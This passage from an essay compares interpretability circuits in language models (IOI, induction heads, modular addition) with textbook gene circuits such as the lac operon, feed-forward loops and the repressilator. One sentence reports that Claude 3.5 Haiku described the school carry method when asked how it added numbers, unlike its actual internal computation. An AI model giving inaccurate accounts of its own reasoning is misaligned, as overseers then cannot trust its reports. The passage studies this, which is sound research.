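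Comparing the circuits' connections would not have shown which pairs transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Two circuits for the same variant, found on separate halves of the data, overlapped by only 0.58. Llama's circuits for adding two numbers and three numbers are another case of circuits that differ in structure but not in function. They overlapped by 0.36, less than most of the pairs that failed both ways, yet each did the other's task as well as the circuit found for that task.

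Sequence completion provides the clearest evidence that changing the prompt doesn't always change the circuit. All nine pairs, three in each model, transferred both ways. The variants differed only in how many tokens the model had to match before it could continue the sequence, so the result doesn't cover changes of wording or subject matter. It agrees with *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, in which circuits for copying common and rare words worked on each other's prompts. The three pairs that changed only the phrasing of the question also lost almost nothing.

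### One faithful circuit from two mechanisms

Most circuit searches return one circuit for each dataset, even when the model processes some prompts differently from others. To see what this can hide, Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks.

In Llama, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding scored 0.60 on entity binding but 0.12 on addition. A search on an equal mixture of both tasks returned a circuit of the same size that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

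The circuit combines connections from the dedicated addition and entity binding circuits. About 28% of its connections appeared in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

This happens because the search averages each connection's score over all the prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one connection scores 10 on addition and 0 on entity binding, and another scores 0 and 10. In an equal mixture, both average 5, so both rank above a connection that scores 2 on everything. The top of the ranking then contains the important connections for both tasks. Averaging also removes connections that matter only rarely. A connection that scores 10 on 1% of the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.1 and drops out.

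Rai and colleagues did not find the effect in two of the nine pairs they tested with a cruder search method. On the mixture of addition and entity binding, that method found a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

The researchers suggest sorting the prompts before searching for circuits. Their method groups prompts on which the same connections score highly, then finds a circuit for each group. It separated different tasks perfectly and largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed both ways. In four of those seven, the groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants, compared with two of seven when the prompts were split at random. For the other 129 pairs, sorting was not consistently better than a random split, so it seems to detect only the most obvious differences.

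### Name order and the inputs to head 9.9

Researchers already knew that unusual prompts could disrupt the IOI circuit. In 2022, Wang and colleagues caused GPT-2 small to make mistakes by repeating both names, and in 2024 *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* found ordinary IOI prompts on which the circuit's output differed greatly from the model's. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt.

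Their method starts from the way a head decides where to attend. Let $x_d$ be the vector at the position that the head attends from, and $x_s$ the vector at a position it could attend to. The raw attention score is

$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

The matrix $\Omega$ comes from the head's weights. The sum on the right splits it into separate channels, each with a direction $u_k$ for one position, a direction $v_k$ for the other and a strength $\sigma_k$. Earlier components can influence the head only by adding something along these directions, and Franco and colleagues call what one component adds along one direction a signal. They remove the most influential signals one at a time until the head's attention falls below a threshold. They treat the removed signals as the cause of the attention, then use the same method to trace the heads that produced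 them.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clean groups by the order of the names, one for prompts with the indirect object first, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave", and one for prompts with the subject first. The rest of the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed more and smaller groups, which depended on the wording. The same change to a prompt can therefore affect the circuit in one model and not in another.

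The two groups in GPT-2 small share many heads and signals, but name mover head 9.9 receives very different signals in them. When the subject comes first, four heads mark the indirect object with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head puts a matching signal at the end of the sentence, and 9.9 attends where the two match. When the indirect object comes first, the signals have vaguer descriptions, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". Franco and colleagues conclude that the same head takes part in two different mechanisms.

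Wang and colleagues' account allows a more modest reading. The S-inhibition heads signal which position to avoid, so their signal has to change when the names swap places, just as a thermostat sends a different signal when a room is too cold than when it is too hot. In their patching experiment, a signal from the other name order made the model choose the wrong name, which suggests that both orders use the same kind of signal. Rai and colleagues' results also suggest this, since the circuit they found on subject-first prompts worked almost as well on the other order as that order's own circuit (0.55 against 0.59).

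The descriptions of the signals are also weaker evidence than the groups. One language model wrote the descriptions and another judged whether they fitted, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the test for a meaningful description. Ablating the "second item" signals would give better evidence for two mechanisms if it impaired performance only on prompts with the subject first.

Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages. In the multilingual model mGPT, IOI circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese grouped by name order first and by language second. The circuits shared most of their heads, but many of the signals were specific to one language.

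### Sentences that the model gets wrong

GPT-2 small rarely ranks the wrong name first, so its errors are easy to overlook. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it did so on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. A hypothetical circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of these prompts but explain none of its errors.

Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. On the second group, a circuit agrees only if it gives the same wrong answer as the model. They tested Wang and colleagues' circuit and circuits from three automated methods, replacing everything outside each circuit with average values. The circuits matched 97.3 to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4 to 41.7% of its errors. Wang and colleagues' circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96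 and reproduced 15.2% of the errors.

Close decisions might explain this gap, because a small inaccuracy in a circuit can change the answer when the model is nearly undecided. Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers on which the model was equally undecided. Most of the gap disappeared in several tests on science questions, but in IOI it remained for every circuit.

Circuits may also reproduce errors poorly because errors are rare, since averaging over prompts gives little weight to connections that few prompts need. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the weight in one search, the resulting circuit reproduced 37.0% of errors instead of 9.3%, while its agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. But rarity can't be the whole explanation. On one set of science questions, the model got 38% of the search prompts wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections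 matched 80.3% of its correct answers and only 54.4% of its errors.

They then looked for what Wang and colleagues' circuit was missing. They restored 63 additional combinations of heads and positions and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of these errors, up from 14.2%, and its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reached 41.3% at best, so the improvement didn't come merely from making the circuit bigger. But because there were far more correct answers than errors, the larger circuit matched 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers, a net gain of only 31 prompts.

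Part of the missing computation concerned the object being given. For the 137 new matches, Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with the corresponding information from a prompt about a snack. This restored the correct name as the answer in 107 of them. In 68 of these cases, the correction disappeared when they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, which suggests that the object affects the answer partly through those heads. The three-step summary of IOI gives no reason to expect different answers for "bone" and "snack".

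The gap between how well a circuit matches a model's correct answers and its errors also depends on the task. In one task, a small model trained partly on code predicts the next argument name in Python documentation, and it gets about 35% of prompts wrong. One circuit found by an automated method matched 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers, so it was mediocre on both but no better on the correct answers.

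### Parts that every task needs

Besides varying the prompts within a task, one can test a circuit on an entirely different task to measure its specificity, or how much more it matters for its own task than for others. A mutation that disables RNA polymerase stops the lac operon, but it also stops every other gene, so it reveals little about how the cell responds to lactose.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested specificity in five models on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, and defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of them. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task $A$ loses when a researcher ablates the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap is

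$$\Delta_A^A - \text{average of } \Delta_A^B \text{ over the other five tasks}$$

A gap of zero means that performance on a task drops as much when another task's circuit is removed as when its own is. Li and Subramani used two search methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching, and built circuits from whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and from individual MLP neurons.

| | Whole components | Individual neurons |
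|---|---|---|
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same, relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |

Circuits made of whole components recur across prompts but are barely specific to their task. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific, but they omit nearly all the neurons the search finds on any one prompt. This may be because different prompts use different neurons, which would be context dependence on a fine scale. The search may also find different neurons on each prompt because it can't reliably rank hundreds of thousands of neurons with similar scores.

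The component circuits overlap mainly because they contain the same MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task.

The search method affected the circuits more than the task did. For the same task, the component circuits from the two methods overlapped by only 0.23 on average, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A researcher comparing circuits from different papers could therefore mistake a difference in method for a difference between tasks.

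There are exceptions for both neuron circuits and circuits of whole components. Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged, so that circuit was not necessary for the task. Li and Subramani ablated only the components of the addition circuit that were not also in another task's circuit. This removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks, so a circuit of whole components can contain parts that matter mainly for one task.

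These results also make shared components weaker evidence of shared mechanisms. Merullo and colleagues found that IOI and the colour task share most of their important heads in GPT-2 Medium, but Li and Subramani point out that two tasks can share components because every task needs them. This objection doesn't apply to Merullo and colleagues' other experiment, in which making four heads behave as they do in IOI corrected most of the model's mistakes on the colour task.

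## From one worked example to a general rule

Someone who understood the lac operon perfectly would still not know how *E. coli* controls its other genes. To generalise from one circuit, biologists need evidence that the same designs recur elsewhere. The best-known evidence concerns network motifs, small wiring patterns that appear in a network far more often than would be expected by chance.

### Counting feed-forward loops

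The systems biologist Uri Alon and colleagues looked for motifs in a map of gene regulation in *E. coli*. The map had 424 nodes, each standing for a gene or an operon, and 519 connections showing which nodes control which. One three-node pattern that stood out was the feed-forward loop, in which X controls Y and Z, and Y also controls Z.

To tell whether a count is surprising, one has to know how many loops a random network would contain. Suppose $E$ connections fall at random among $N$ nodes. Any particular connection then exists with a probability of about $E/N^2$. There are about $N^3$ ways to choose X, Y and Z, and a loop needs three connections, so the expected number of loops is

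$$N^3\left(\frac{E}{N^2}\right)^3 = \left(\frac{E}{N}\right)^3 = \left(\frac{519}{424}\right)^3 \approx 1.8$$

John Wentworth's *Book Review* of Alon's textbook, *An Introduction to Systems Biology*, cites Alon's count of 42 loops, compared with 1.7 ± 1.3 expected by chance. There were also 40 genes that regulate themselves, where chance predicts about one.

This comparison overstates how unusual the motif is, because real networks have a few genes that control many others, and these hubs alone produce some loops. In 2002 Ron Milo, Alon and colleagues used random networks in which every node kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections. They counted 40 feed-forward loops in the real network and about seven in the random ones, so hubs explain some of the excess but not most of it.

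Alon's group also studied what individual loops do. Zimmer (2006), in *Waiting for the Electrician, or Someone Like Him*, describes one that controls when *E. coli* builds the spinning tails it swims with. Stress switches on X, which switches on both the tail genes and Y. Y also switches on the tail genes. If the stress lets up briefly, X stops, but enough of Y's protein remains to keep construction going, so the loop filters out short interruptions. Construction stops only if the stress stays away until Y's protein is gone.

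### One diagram, several behaviours

A feed-forward loop's behaviour depends on how Z combines its two inputs as well as on the wiring, so a biologist can't tell from the wiring alone whether the loop is such a filter. Suppose that both X and Y activate Z.

| What Z needs | When X switches on | When X switches off |
|---|---|---|
| X or Y | Z starts at once | Z continues until Y's protein runs low |
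| X and Y | Z waits until Y's protein builds up | Z stops at once |

The "or" version ignores brief interruptions, and the "and" version ignores brief bursts. The length of the delay depends on Y's half-life and the level at which Y affects Z. If Y's protein has a half-life of 30 minutes and affects Z above half its maximum level, the delay is 30 minutes in both versions. If the threshold is a quarter of the maximum, Z stays on for 60 minutes after X stops in the "or" version, but the delay before Z starts in the "and" version is only about 12 minutes. If Y represses Z instead of activating it, the loop can produce a pulse, in which Z starts with X and stops once Y has built up.

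In 2006 Piers Ingram, Michael Stumpf and Jaroslav Stark made this objection using a model of another common motif, the bi-fan, in which two genes both control the same two other genes. They found that the bi-fan could respond in many ways, depending on details that the wiring diagram leaves out.

Other critics doubted that usefulness explains why motifs are common. Zimmer describes a French study of related yeast species, which found that feed-forward loops had changed as much as other connections. If the loops were vital, evolution should have preserved them better. The researchers also examined several motifs in yeast and found that none of the main steps of information processing took place inside them, and that the genes mattered only as parts of much larger networks.

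Otto Cordero and Paulien Hogeweg (2006) then showed that feed-forward loops can become common without selection for them. They simulated a network in which genes gained, lost and duplicated binding sites, and the whole genome occasionally doubled. After about 100 generations, some genes had become hubs and feed-forward loops had appeared in large numbers. Duplication can easily add loops, because if a cell copies Z together with its binding sites, X and Y control the copy as well, and one loop becomes two.

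In the passage that Wentworth quotes, Alon answers that evolution tinkers at random but "converges again and again onto a defined set of circuit elements". Some evidence beyond the raw count supports this. Each of the three connections in a feed-forward loop can activate or repress, which gives eight types, and two of them make up 80% of the loops in *E. coli*. Many of the same motifs also appear in the networks that control animal development and in networks of nerve cells. Random rewiring doesn't obviously favour two types out of eight, although duplication could multiply whichever types happened to come first.

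The two sides are partly answering different questions. Cordero and Hogeweg's simulation shows that abundance is poor evidence of function, but it doesn't count against the experiments on the swimming tails. Zimmer suggests that loops may arise as a side effect and that some later turn out to be useful. A biologist who finds a new loop should therefore test whether it acts as a filter.

Generalising from bacteria in particular also calls for caution. Frank (2024), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, argues that systems biologists tend to expect natural selection to refine every small feature of a circuit, although selection on such features is often weak compared with chance. Selection should work best in bacteria, which have huge populations and little room for spare proteins. If so, the bacterial networks in which biologists found the first motifs may be tidier than those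 of animals.

### Universality

The corresponding idea in interpretability is universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as one of three "speculative claims". They had found curve detectors in four image-recognition networks with different designs, but called this evidence anecdotal. They wrote that if universality holds, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features, but if it is mostly false, researchers would have to study a handful of important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

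Olah took the comparison with gene regulation further in a rough note, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). Gene regulatory networks and neural networks are both graphs of excitation and inhibition, and Olah thought they share some motifs. For example, a circuit that recognises dogs' heads has separate pathways for heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other much as CI and Cro do in the lambda switch.

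The note also points out that biologists' methods for finding motifs are hard to apply to neural networks because they assume that most possible connections are absent. Alon's map has 519 connections out of about 180,000 possible ones. In a neural network, a neuron usually has some connection, however weak, to every neuron in the next layer, so nearly every pattern is present everywhere. Researchers have to decide which weights are too small to count before they can look for motifs, and the motifs they find may depend on that choice.

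Olah compares universality to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at the same solution. Bats and dolphins, for example, converged on the ability to echolocate. Two networks that share a circuit have converged more closely, on the mechanism behind an ability, which Olah likens to the same mutation arising several times independently. Evidence that many models can do a task is therefore not evidence that they do it the same way.

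### The examples that reach a textbook

Wentworth's review uses Alon's book to argue more broadly that evolved systems can be understandable. It opens with a biologist who used a genetic algorithm to evolve an electronic circuit and asked an engineer to explain it. The engineer refused, because nobody had designed the circuit to be understood. Wentworth once thought that organisms and deep neural networks would be just as opaque, and credits the book as a major reason for thinking otherwise. The book describes many evolved biological systems that people can understand.

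A reader objected in the comments that a textbook can include only what researchers have worked out. Suppose a cell has 50 simple mechanisms and 50 messy ones, and biologists have solved 45 of the simple ones and five of the messy ones. In a textbook that covered every solved mechanism, 90% would be simple, though only half of the cell's mechanisms are. Another reader pointed out that the same bias could affect each example. Loops and complicated connections are harder to detect, so a map of the known connections will look simpler than the real network.

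Wentworth called the first objection natural but replied that an unsolved system isn't necessarily opaque. Researchers can show that a system is understandable by understanding it, but they can never be certain that it is opaque. Cryptography suggests that some opaque systems exist, but Wentworth had often judged systems in several fields hopelessly opaque and had usually been wrong. On this view, the best evidence that a particular system is opaque is how hard capable people have tried and failed to understand it.

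This is a reasonable case for optimism before anyone has studied a system, but it doesn't remove the bias. Wentworth's own record has the same weakness, because people discover that such a judgement was wrong only when someone solves the system. The first objection applies less to motif counts, since they cover every known connection instead of a few chosen successes, but the second still applies. Motif counts also show only that a network isn't random, and a network can be far from random and still be hard to understand.

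Interpretability researchers can test generality more directly, by checking whether an exemplar holds in each of a dozen models. They have done this with two of their best-known exemplars.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

The first is the induction head, which continues "Mr D" with "urs" after an earlier head has recorded which token preceded each token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined such a head by its ability to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, where phrases remembered from training don't help.

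Olsson and colleagues hypothesised that such heads are responsible for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning means using information in the prompt without any change to the model's weights, and researchers measure it in two ways. One is few-shot accuracy: the prompt gives a few examples of a task, and the model has to do the next one. The other is the fall in the model's loss (its prediction error) as a text goes on, for instance

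$$L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where $L_t$ is the average loss on the $t$-th token. Olsson and colleagues chose the second measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers during training. Induction heads formed early and abruptly, at the same time as in-context learning improved. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads could form sooner, the improvement came sooner too. Knocking out the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the researchers had only correlations and called their case circumstantial. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong in small models without MLP blocks and medium in large ones.

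Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the claim against a rival explanation based on function vector heads, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function vector heads carry information about what the task is. To find them, researchers shuffle the answers in a few-shot prompt's examples, so that "Greece" might go with "Beijing" and the task is no longer clear. They then patch in each head's average output from intact prompts and look for heads that make the right answer more likely.

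Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly different heads. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score did not overlap. But heads that scored high on one tended to score fairly high on the other, so removing the best induction heads also removes some function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed the top heads of each kind while sparing the top 2% of the other.

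| Measure | Remove induction heads | Remove function vector heads |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot accuracy, models above 1 billion parameters | About the same loss as removing random heads | Large loss |
| Improvement between tokens 50 and 500, models above 345 million parameters | Larger loss | Smaller loss |

Much of the disagreement with the 2022 work thus comes from the choice of measure. Model size also matters, because the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the smallest model, and the gap widened as the models grew. Yin and Steinhardt concluded that their results challenge strong versions of universality.

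Induction heads are nearly universal. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found at least one very strong induction head in each of eight small open models. But the models with a stronger top induction head were not reliably better at in-context learning, and ablating the MLP block in the same layer did at least about as much damage as ablating the head. A component can therefore be present in far more models than it is important in.

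Later accounts vary in how much of this they keep. Barez and colleagues say the ablation evidence applies only to the small attention-only model, and add that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents induction heads, under the heading "The Prototypical Circuit", as an early case of tracing a complex capability to a specific algorithm. A reader who took this to include few-shot learning in large models would wrongly expect ablating induction heads to ruin it. Olsson and colleagues had warned about both the measure and the size of the models.

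### Training without copying

Yin and Steinhardt also noticed that many function vector heads behave like induction heads early in training and change later, but they saw no heads change in the other direction. They speculated that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. Testing a developmental claim like this requires an experiment on the training process.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model but ignored its loss on every token that it could have predicted by copying from an earlier repetition. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training text. The model therefore got little training signal for copying, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences ended up 66% below that of a normally trained model. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random had almost no such effect in the first 5,000 steps,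 so the drop came from the choice of tokens, not the smaller amount of training.

Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 tasks that require an answer from outside the prompt, such as giving "Cairo" for "Egypt" after seeing two other countries with their capitals. The model that had not been trained to copy averaged 19.5%, and the normal one averaged 20.6%. Some of the normal model's successes came from repeating an answer that appeared among the examples. When they excluded such cases, the model not trained to copy scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%. Both models also developed the ability at about the same point in training.

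So the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads isn't necessary for this kind of in-context learning. The experiment can't rule out a smaller role, because some copying survived, and one head in the altered model reached the score that 12 of 128 heads reached in the normal one. The main comparison used only one training run of each kind, although two further pairs of runs and a larger model showed similar trends.

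Design choices affect induction heads too. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in component for copying. They copied better than ordinary models but had only four induction heads, while the ordinary models had 13 to 15 on the same test. Training seems to produce induction heads when a model needs to copy and has no easier way to do it.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations on three models based on the same 3-billion-parameter design. One was a standard model, one grew from four layers by duplicating layers during training, and one ran some of its layers twice. In all three, function vector heads mattered more for few-shot learning and induction heads more for the fall in loss. But the grown and looped models relied on induction heads more than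 the standard one did, so the relative importance of the two kinds of head can change even when size and training data stay the same.

The grown model also had its strongest induction heads at regular intervals through its layers. Ten of the top 12 descended from two heads in the original four layers, though someone who saw only the finished network might think that training had found the same solution independently each time. This resembles Cordero and Hogeweg's point that a pattern can recur because genes were duplicated. The copied heads still do useful work, since ablating them hurts the model.

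Researchers are already splitting the newer exemplar into subtypes too. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) sorts function vector heads into "writers" and "cancellers". In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) divide induction heads into those that copy single tokens and those that copy whole words or concepts. When they ablated the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

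### Clocks and pizzas

The second exemplar comes from arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo a fixed number, where the count returns to zero at that number, like the hours on a clock. They reported fully reverse-engineering the algorithm the transformers learned.

The network places each number on a circle and adds by rotation. With 113 as the modulus and a frequency $\omega = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, the steps are:

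1. Represent $a$ by $\cos\omega a$ and $\sin\omega a$, and $b$ likewise.
2. Combine them with the identity $\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\sin\omega b$, and its counterpart for the sine.
3. Give each possible answer $c$ a logit proportional to $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

One frequency isn't enough in practice. With $k = 1$, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.998, nearly a tie. With $k = 40$, the right answer still scores 1, but the neighbour scores −0.61. Adding the scores for both frequencies gives 2 for the right answer and 0.39 for the neighbour. The trained networks use several frequencies at once.

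*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) called this the clock algorithm and found that very similar networks often use another one, the pizza algorithm. Instead of rotating, the network averages the two points:

$$\frac{\cos\omega a + \cos\omega b}{2} = \cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}$$

The same holds for the sine. On a clock face, 8 + 6 gives 2, and the midpoint between 8 and 6 lies towards 7. The midpoint between 3 and 11, which also add up to 2, lies towards 1. Every pair with this sum has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7, so the line identifies the answer. When the two numbers sit opposite each other, as 4 and 10 do, their midpoint is the centre of the clock. The centre lies on every such line, so the network has to rely on its other frequencies.

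The logits in a clock network therefore depend only on the sum of the two numbers, while those in a pizza network also depend on the difference between them and are weaker when the numbers are far apart on the circle. When the researchers varied the networks' width and attention strength, the networks switched abruptly from one algorithm to the other, and many ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel. Yet *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites both papers for the statement that "the internal algorithm has been fully reverse-engineered", as if there were only one.

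Whether this counts against universality depends on how much detail an algorithm has to include. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza are versions of one more abstract algorithm. That may be right, but an account broad enough to cover both isn't enough to predict whether a given network will struggle with 4 + 10. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found similarly mixed results for a wider class of mathematical operations. All the networks used circuits from one family, but which of those circuits a particular network learned was arbitrary.

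In other cases the exemplar applied more widely than researchers expected. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in a model that generates images of the answers. Researchers can also miss an exemplar in a new setting because of how they analyze the network. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found a dense mixture of frequencies and concluded that the task needed a different and messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* attributes that mixture to the choice of analysis. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. For example, 6 is $3^3$ and 4 is $3^4$, so their product is $3^7$, which equals 3, the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. When the researchers relabelled the numbers by their exponents, they found that the network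 was doing addition on a circle.

### Addition in language models

Language models learn ordinary rather than modular addition from text, while learning many other things. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, attributed this ability to a "bag of heuristics". They found many neurons that each follow a simple rule, such as responding when the answer falls within a certain range or leaves a certain remainder. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied some of the same models and reached a conclusion much closer to Nanda and colleagues'. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and add them with a version of the clock algorithm.

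These accounts may be two descriptions of the same thing. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 responds once every ten numbers, which is the pattern a circle with a period of 10 would produce. The straight part of the helix, which tracks the size of a number, could support the rules about ranges.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar split when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the carry-the-one method taught in school.

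Researchers who had studied the small networks knew to look for circles in language models. But the small networks gave them no reason to expect a separate estimate of size, because a number on a clock face has no size. Nor could researchers tell from these networks which circles a language model would use. Kantamneni and Tegmark found periods such as 10 and 100, which suit numbers written in decimal.

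### Recurrence within and between model families

Researchers can't reverse-engineer every model by hand to see whether an exemplar recurs. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a way to test whether two models solve a task the same way without first working out how either one does it. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then compare internal representations. The score is 0 if a model is always closer to its own variants than to the other model, and 1 if its variants and the other model are equally close to it on average.

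The method was tested on small transformers, each using one of six known algorithms to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list, and two counted. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting model averaged only 0.01, so the score also reflects how different two algorithms are.

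Sun and Toneva then applied it to the IOI task in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier studies had found one circuit across GPT-2 sizes and a different one across Pythia sizes. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. On this evidence, a circuit found in a small model is a fair guide to larger models in the same family, at least up to about 3 billion parameters, but a poor guide to models from another family.

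However, the models in a family also share their training data and most of their design, which could make their representations similar even if their algorithms differ. The check on known algorithms doesn't settle this, because those models didn't belong to families in this sense. A better test would compare models that share a design and a task but are known to use different algorithms. Clock and pizza networks would be good candidates.

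## Does the warning carry over from cells to networks?

The textbook accounts of gene circuits and of neural circuits have failed in similar ways, which makes it tempting to conclude that interpretability is repeating molecular biology's mistakes. Many people have made parts of that argument, though nobody seems to have published all of it. In full, it goes like this:

1. Biologists simplified their exemplars when they taught them.
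2. Some of those simplifications led people to expect the wrong things.
3. Interpretability researchers choose, simplify and pass on their exemplars in a similar way.
4. Neural networks share the features of cells that caused the trouble.
5. So interpretability researchers risk getting a wrong picture of what networks do.

The first premise is easy to accept, since textbook drawings of the lac operon usually show only one of its three operators, and the usual diagram of the lambda switch leaves out CII. The other premises are harder to judge, because an analogy between two cases supports a conclusion about the second only if it shares whatever produced the result in the first. Olah's *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* offered many such comparisons and advised readers to take them "with a big grain of salt".

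The conclusion also depends less on the analogy with cells than it once did, because the original IOI experiments already show that the three-step account wrongly predicts what happens when researchers remove certain heads. The analogy is most useful for circuits that nobody has tested as thoroughly, where biologists' experience may suggest which mistakes to look for.

### Who was misled

The claim that the textbook account of glucose is a distortion is based on what the account implies, not on a measurement of what students believe. Few students will ever test the account's prediction about a mutant without the repressor, so the most likely consequence is that an examiner marks a wrong answer as correct.

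The specialists closest to these circuits were harder to mislead. Monod doubted to the end of his life that cAMP was the full explanation, and other specialists later designed the experiments that showed it wasn't. But specialists missed things too. In 1984 biologists still regarded two of the lac operators as evolutionary leftovers. That view fits the textbook drawing, but it may have led to the drawing rather than come from it.

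People who work one step away from a textbook example are more likely to repeat a mistake about it. The recent papers that disagree about what Cro does were about gut bacteria and *Pseudomonas* genomes, so the researchers had little reason to go back to the experiments on lambda. People in that position rely on summaries, and the mistake then appears in research papers as well as in lectures.

Engineers provide a better test of the second premise because they build from the textbook account. If that account leaves out something important, what they build should not work as expected.

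### Building with textbook parts

In 2000 two teams built gene circuits that do not exist in nature. *The Moore's Law of Synthetic Gene Circuits* recounts how Jim Collins and Tim Gardner made a toggle switch, in which two repressors turn off each other's genes, and how Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler made an oscillator, the repressilator. Both circuits reused the repressors LacI, from the lac operon, and CI, from lambda.

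The repressilator is a ring of three genes that make the proteins LacI, TetR and CI. LacI represses the gene for TetR, TetR represses the gene for CI, and CI represses the gene for LacI. When LacI is plentiful, TetR runs low, so CI builds up and shuts off LacI. TetR then recovers, and the cycle continues. Biologists had proposed since the 1960s that cells might keep time with feedback of this general kind. According to *Epistemic artifacts and the modal dimension of modeling*, they had no direct confirmation that such a mechanism could work in a cell until people built one.

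Elowitz and Leibler designed the ring with a simple model of how much RNA and protein each gene makes. In the model, the steady state gives way to lasting oscillations only if

$$\frac{(1+\beta)^2}{\beta} < R$$

Here $\beta$ is the decay rate of the proteins divided by the decay rate of the RNA, and $R$ is larger when the promoters are stronger and the repressors act more steeply. If proteins and RNA last equally long, the left side is 4. If the RNA lasts 2 minutes and the proteins last an hour, $\beta$ is 1/30 and the left side is about 32, so the condition is much harder to meet. To shorten the proteins' lives, the builders gave each repressor a tag that marks it for destruction by the cell.

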